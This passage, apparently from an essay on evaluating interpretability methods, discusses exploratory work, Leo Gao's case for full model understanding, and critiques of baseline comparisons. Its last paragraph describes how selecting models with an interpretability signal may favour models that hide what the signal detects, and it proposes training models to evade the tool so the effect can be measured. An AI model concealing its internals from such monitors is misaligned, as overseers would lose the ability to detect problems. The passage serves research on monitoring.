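For exploratory work, the team suggests following curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, then finding an objective test or moving on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploration from its framework because the purpose is to generate hypotheses. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey's team at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not much help in reaching it. An exploratory tool therefore doesn't need to beat a baseline before anyone uses it. Hypotheses generated with the tool still need testing on new data, and a claim that it is good for generating them needs a comparison with what people find without it.

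Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, while printing values gives only small clues. He adds that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Gao accepts that the field needs measurements, but wants stricter ones. One such test would replace a model's activations with values predicted from the explanations and check that the model still performs well. By his account, every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Skill scores on the strictest tests would also all be zero, and couldn't show which approach was making progress.

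A commenter replied that full understanding may be impossible, because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than pragmatic methods do. A skill score can test this weaker aim, with the pragmatic methods as the reference.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparison with simple baselines drives out understanding. In its account, researchers do the extra work of using activations, compete against methods that skip that work, and end up continuing whatever improves the score. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which can describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain. The risk is plausible, but the example is weak because it doesn't show researchers losing an insight when a baseline beat it. The DeepMind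 team's allowance for confirmed predictions also answers part of the objection.

A comment on Gao's post raises a different objection that is harder to answer with the usual score. If developers use an interpretability signal to decide which models to keep or how to train them, they may select models that hide what the signal detects. A tool's skill before this selection is weak evidence of its skill afterwards. Researchers could measure the effect by training one copy of a model to evade the tool and another to evade the reference, then scoring both methods again on each copy.
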